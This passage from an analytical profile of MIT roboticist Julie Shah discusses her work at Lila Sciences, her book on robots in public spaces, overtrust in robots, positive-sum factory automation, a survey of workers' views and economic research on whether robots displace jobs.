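Shah is also Chief Robotics Officer of Lila Sciences, a startup with offices in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Rafael Gómez-Bombarelli of MIT's Department of Materials Science and Engineering (DMSE) co-founded the company and is its chief science officer. Lila builds automated laboratories in which AI directs how experiments are planned, run and analyzed, as MIT DMSE's *AI-driven labs aim to accelerate materials discovery* (2025) explains.

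Lila's profile of Shah gives no start date, but she probably joined the company after April 2024, when Gallagher listed her many other positions without mentioning Lila. The profile doesn't describe her duties either. Lila Sciences' *Technical Program Manager, Robotics* (2026), a job advertisement posted in May, describes a robotics team that builds autonomous systems for experiments across the company and handles the hardware, controls, software and links to AI. Someone with Shah's title would normally oversee such a team. The laboratories probably also face a version of the problem that Tercio addressed, with many machines competing for the same space and time.

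AeroAstro professors have taken senior jobs outside MIT before. In 2019–20 David Miller took a year's leave to be chief technology officer of the Aerospace Corporation, and David Mindell took six months' leave to work with Humatics, a startup. Lila Sciences lists Shah's post at the company and her MIT headship as current and mentions no leave. The department's strategic plan favors closer ties with startups but sets no rules for faculty who work at one. Shah seems not to have spoken publicly about holding both posts or dividing her time between them.

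## Public views on robots, work and safety

Shah's experiments involved people who had agreed to work with a robot, but her public writing is often about people who haven't. *What To Expect When You're Expecting Robots* (Major and Shah, 2020) describes for general readers the move of robots from factories to sidewalks, shops and homes. Shah's coauthor, Laura Major, was then chief technology officer of Motional, a self-driving car company.

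### Robots among bystanders

A factory can train its workers and fence off its machines, but on a street, most of the people near a robot are bystanders who have had no training and may not know the robot is there. Major gave MINDWORKS the example of a pedestrian who can't see whether a car has a driver. The pedestrian doesn't know what the car can detect or where it is going, but still has to decide whether to cross.

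Robots also misread people. A delivery robot may give the same amount of room to a traffic cone and to someone pushing a stroller while balancing a cup of coffee, whereas a human passerby would step aside for the person. Shah believes robots can learn such cues, but she told MIT News that the book *What to Expect When You're Expecting Robots* puts "equal emphasis" on changing streets and social habits to suit robots. Cities might build robot lanes, like bike lanes. Robots from different manufacturers could carry a common sensor to detect each other, and crossing guards could have batons that signal all nearby robots to stop.

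The idea of a common sensor comes from aviation. In 1956, when pilots could largely fly where they pleased, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon. Two years later the United States created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration. Most planes today carry a system that picks up signals from other planes' transponders, warns pilots of a possible collision and works out how to avoid it. Major also pointed to the industry's practice of reporting near misses, which lets people learn from mistakes that hurt nobody. She warned that accidents rose after each new generation of cockpit automation, then fell steeply.

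Aviation is a better model for keeping robots away from each other than for protecting bystanders. The collision-avoidance system detects only planes with transponders and warns trained pilots, whereas a child on a sidewalk has neither a transponder nor training. Near-miss reports would transfer more easily, but rival companies would have to share them, and a regulator would probably have to make them do so.

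In 2017, San Francisco limited the number of delivery robots because they were crowding its sidewalks and endangering older people with disabilities. According to MIT News, the limit improved safety but may have held back innovation. Shah and Major hope cities can avoid choosing between safety and innovation by planning for robots.

### Too much trust

In *Things to Come*, a 2020 Publishers Weekly interview, Shah compared the danger of robots that nearly always work to that of GPS in cars. The better GPS worked, the more likely drivers were to follow it when they shouldn't have, and some ended up in lakes.

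She gave MINDWORKS a more worrying example, an experiment at Georgia Tech in which a robot led people out of a building during a simulated fire. Half of the participants had just watched the robot malfunction and go in circles, but they still followed it, even into a dark closet with no exit. Shah added that people tend to trust a robot more if it looks human, whether or not it deserves that trust, so designers should consider this when choosing a robot's appearance.

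Shah also objects to blaming accidents on the people who get hurt. Industrial robots kill a few people every year, and often the victim had forced open the door of a safety cage. In her account, the robot didn't work properly and someone had to keep going in to reset its stock. Shutting it down correctly meant a slow restart, and the company was monitoring the worker's productivity. Another warning in the manual wouldn't change these conditions, but a robot that restarted quickly would remove much of the reason to force the door.

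### Reviews of the book

Publishers Weekly called *What to Expect When You're Expecting Robots* (2020) timely, and Library Journal praised it as accessible to lay readers.

Thomas Arnold, who studies the ethics of human-robot interaction at Tufts University, reviewed *What to Expect When You're Expecting Robots* for AI and Faith. He liked the book's idea of "societal entropy", a measure of how many unexpected situations a setting can produce. A road with a fallen branch and a curious child has much more of it than a clear road. If people make a setting more orderly, a robot needs less common sense to work there.

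But Arnold wanted more about disability, and cited a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that blocked a crosswalk and stranded a wheelchair user in the road. Arnold also faults the book for overlooking earlier research on social norms for robots and for discussing too little which norms collecting training data might violate. The point about disability is the most serious for the book's proposals, because a city that rearranges its sidewalks for robots could make them worse for people who already have trouble using them.

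### Positive-sum automation

Shah found a different problem in factories, where companies were getting little out of robots. She admitted to MIT that workplaces used few robots in the way her group had expected, explaining that bringing a robot into a workplace is still "a very human process" and requires systems that are more flexible and easier to use. She learned this by working with social scientists at MIT's Industrial Performance Center, where she became faculty director. She and Ben Armstrong, the center's executive director, also lead its Work of the Future Initiative, which grew out of an MIT task force that ran from 2018 to 2020.

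Armstrong and Shah presented the idea of positive-sum automation, which raises productivity and keeps the work flexible, in a 2023 Harvard Business Review article, *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots*. Armstrong explained in MIT News' *3 Questions* that a company that automates a repetitive process usually gains productivity but loses flexibility, because the process becomes more expensive to change or adjust to suit a worker. Armstrong and Shah call this trade-off zero-sum.

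Much of the trade-off comes from the cost of installation. Brown reports in *How smaller firms can harness the potential of collaborative robots* that Shah told a conference that fitting a robot into a production line generally costs four to five times as much as the robot itself. At that rate, a $50,000 robot would cost another $200,000 to $250,000 to install, and even a small change to the line may mean paying outside experts again. Unlike a carmaker, a small shop that makes many different parts can't spread that cost over a long production run. In MIT AeroAstro's *Prof. Julie Shah in MIT Spectrum*, Shah lists cost and robots' limited dexterity among the reasons only one in ten US manufacturers has a robot. To judge whether a robot can do a task, she suggests asking whether you could do it "with oven mitts on".

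Shah wants the people who know the job to program the robot. A worker might wear a headset and talk through the steps, and software would turn the recording into a program. She called this "the dream of the future". She also thinks factories need people in order to improve. One worker who oversaw several robots told her he could now spend 20% of his time thinking about how to improve the process.

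In the Manufacturing Leadership Council's *M2030 Perspective*, Shah warned that a factory that buys a robot because it can't find a machinist will at first need more labor and more skill. Someone has to redesign the process, program the robot and learn to fix it, which can take months.

Automation seems to have gone well at a maker of cutting tools in New Hampshire. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Armstrong, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which Shah co-wrote, describes how the company put robots and advanced machines throughout its factories to make workers faster and free them to solve problems on the floor. The workers learned to use the machines and taught each other. Sam Sayer, who had worked in factories for years before seeing a robot, now trains his colleagues. Machine operators can also move into process jobs that need more skill and pay more.

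An aerospace manufacturer in Ohio had similar hopes. It hired an outside firm to train the robot and gave the robot a name so that workers would accept it as a "teammate", but they didn't. Some thought it threatened their jobs, and others noticed that it often stopped and that they could load parts faster themselves.

The two stories fit the theory, but the paper gives no figures for pay, output or staffing at either company, and the Ohio robot may have failed simply because it was slow. The initiative also looks for successes. Its Automation Clinic, which takes researchers and students into companies, had studied more than 20 by 2023. MIT Industrial Performance Center's *Automation Clinic* describes a film series about companies that "have excelled" in positive-sum automation. Such cases can show that positive-sum automation is possible, but not how common it is.

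"Flexibility" also has two meanings in this work. Armstrong's explanation is mainly about how easily a company can change its production, while the clinic's definition refers to flexibility "for workers". A production line that can switch products in an hour is flexible for the company, but its workers may have no more control over their tasks than before. Armstrong told MIT News that it is "an open question" whether jobs get better at companies that adopt robots.

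### What workers expect

Armstrong and colleagues designed a survey of workers' views, which the polling company Ipsos carried out in January 2024. They describe the sample as more than 9,000 workers in nine countries, although their country figures add up to 8,868. More than half, 4,833, were in the United States.

Amazon sponsored the survey, and the researchers say they worked independently. The company also has a partnership with MIT, announced in October 2023. Shah explained in Manufacturing Leadership Council's *Dialogue* that it pays for graduate students to study new technology inside small and medium-sized companies. Amazon uses robots heavily in its warehouses, so it benefits if people believe that workers welcome automation. An earlier International Monetary Fund working paper without Amazon's sponsorship, *Automation, Skills and the Future of Work* (Mulas-Granados, Varghese and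 colleagues, 2019), reached a similar overall result, finding that 11,000 workers were on the whole more positive than negative.

Each figure below is the share of workers who expected automation and new technology to affect their own work positively, minus the share who expected a negative effect. For example, if 30% expected a positive effect and 35% a negative one, the figure would be −5.

| Country | Safety and comfort | Pay | Control over work | Skills and career | Job security |
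|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30 | −1 | 14 | 35 | −5 |
| United Kingdom | 29 | 3 | 19 | 34 | 1 |
| Germany | 33 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 11 |
| Italy | 46 | 18 | 40 | 36 | 14 |
| Japan | 34 | 7 | 16 | 25 | 2 |

Only the United States had negative figures. Across all nine countries, people were much more hopeful about safety than about pay. Occupational Health & Safety's *Automation Has a Positive Impact on Workplace Safety, Global Workers Say* (2024) reported that 44.9% expected new technology to make their jobs safer, and said this suggests that automation "significantly improves workplace safety". The survey measured expectations, not injuries, so it can't show that automation improves safety.

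Workers whose jobs involved solving complex problems were more positive. Among office workers who often did routine tasks, the figure for job security was 25 for those who also often solved problems and −5 for those who didn't. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that employers could mix problem-solving into routine jobs. That might help, but people with more interesting jobs may also have better employers and more reason to feel secure.

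The survey also included an experiment on two ideas that Armstrong had illustrated with real companies. In Stackpole's *How companies can pursue 'positive-sum automation'*, Armstrong describes a hospital system that let administrative staff help choose which of their tasks to automate and trained them to program the software. The staff were thrilled to be rid of their dullest work. A small manufacturer trained its workers, raised their wages and tied bonuses to machining hours.

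In the experiment, everyone read about an imaginary technology called Alpha. One group learned only that their employer would introduce it. A second group also read that they could give input on how to use it, and a third that they could earn a bonus if it made them more productive. The bonus made people slightly more positive about Alpha, by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The offer of input had no significant effect.

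This complicates the case for positive-sum automation, which relies on workers' input. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that reading about a chance to give input may be too weak a test. The hospital staff, by contrast, had a real say. But people also only read about the bonus, and it still had an effect, though a very small one. Workers may have heard promises of consultation before and stopped believing them.

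### Do robots replace workers?

Shah told Publishers Weekly in 2020 that factory robots may raise productivity "at the expense of worker satisfaction" by making jobs less social and less varied. On September 21, 2021, she briefed Massachusetts legislators on the findings of MIT's task force. According to her slides, published as *MIT Work of the Future* (2021), about 63% of the jobs people did in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940. New technology had therefore created much work as well as destroying some.

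The briefing's figures on pay were less encouraging. Between 1948 and 1978, US output per hour rose 108% and the pay of production and nonsupervisory workers rose 95%. Between 1978 and 2016, output per hour rose another 66%, but their pay rose only 10%. The slides include no claim that robots caused this gap, but the figures show that higher productivity doesn't guarantee higher pay.

Armstrong went further than Shah at a 2022 conference. "We don't see automation displacing workers — in fact, it's the opposite", he said, arguing that companies that invest in robots tend to hire more people. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found losses when they looked beyond individual companies. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), they compared local labor markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007 and estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work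 by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

Both findings can be true. Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo found in *Competing with Robots* (2020) that French manufacturers that bought robots added workers, but their competitors shrank, and overall employment tended to fall. Suppose two companies each employ 100 people. One buys robots, wins orders from the other and grows to 110, while its rival shrinks to 80. A researcher who visits the first company sees ten new jobs, but the industry has lost ten. Armstrong and colleagues cite the French study for the link between technology, productivity and wages within companies, but do not discuss what happened to the competitors.

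Shah replies to the pessimists that results depend on how companies use the technology. Research from Germany gives some support to the broader idea that job losses are not inevitable. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that new service jobs fully offset the losses in manufacturing, and that many existing workers moved to new tasks in the same plant. Young people entering the labor market suffered most of the harm.

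But good management at one company doesn't rule out the effect found in France, because a company that uses robots well may take even more orders from its rivals. Positive-sum automation can benefit a company and its workers but reduce employment elsewhere, unless demand for the product grows enough. Shah's claim that robots can enhance workers instead of replacing them is therefore plausible for particular workplaces, but the evidence doesn't support it as a forecast for the whole economy.

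These studies mostly cover older industrial robots, and newer technology may have different effects. MIT's Industrial Performance Center has since studied generative AI at more than 20 companies. When it introduced the results in 2026, the center said the effect of new technologies on job quality was still "largely unclear".

### AI risks

Shah told MINDWORKS that a lot worried her about bringing AI and robots into people's lives. She worried most about the questions engineers fail to ask when they start designing a technology, largely because nobody has trained them to. She tried to change that through SERC.

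Shah has also warned about the safety of systems that learn. Machine learning helps a robot adapt to people, but it makes the robot's behavior harder to test. Engineers have little data on how people behave around robots, and local habits vary by city and intersection. Simulators never fully match the real world, and this mismatch causes the blind spots she studied. She has publicly warned of other risks, including misplaced trust, injuries, worse jobs and a growing gap between large manufacturers and small ones that can't afford robots.

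Shah makes no statement in these interviews, articles and talks about catastrophic risk from advanced AI or about pausing its development, so they do not show what she thinks about either.
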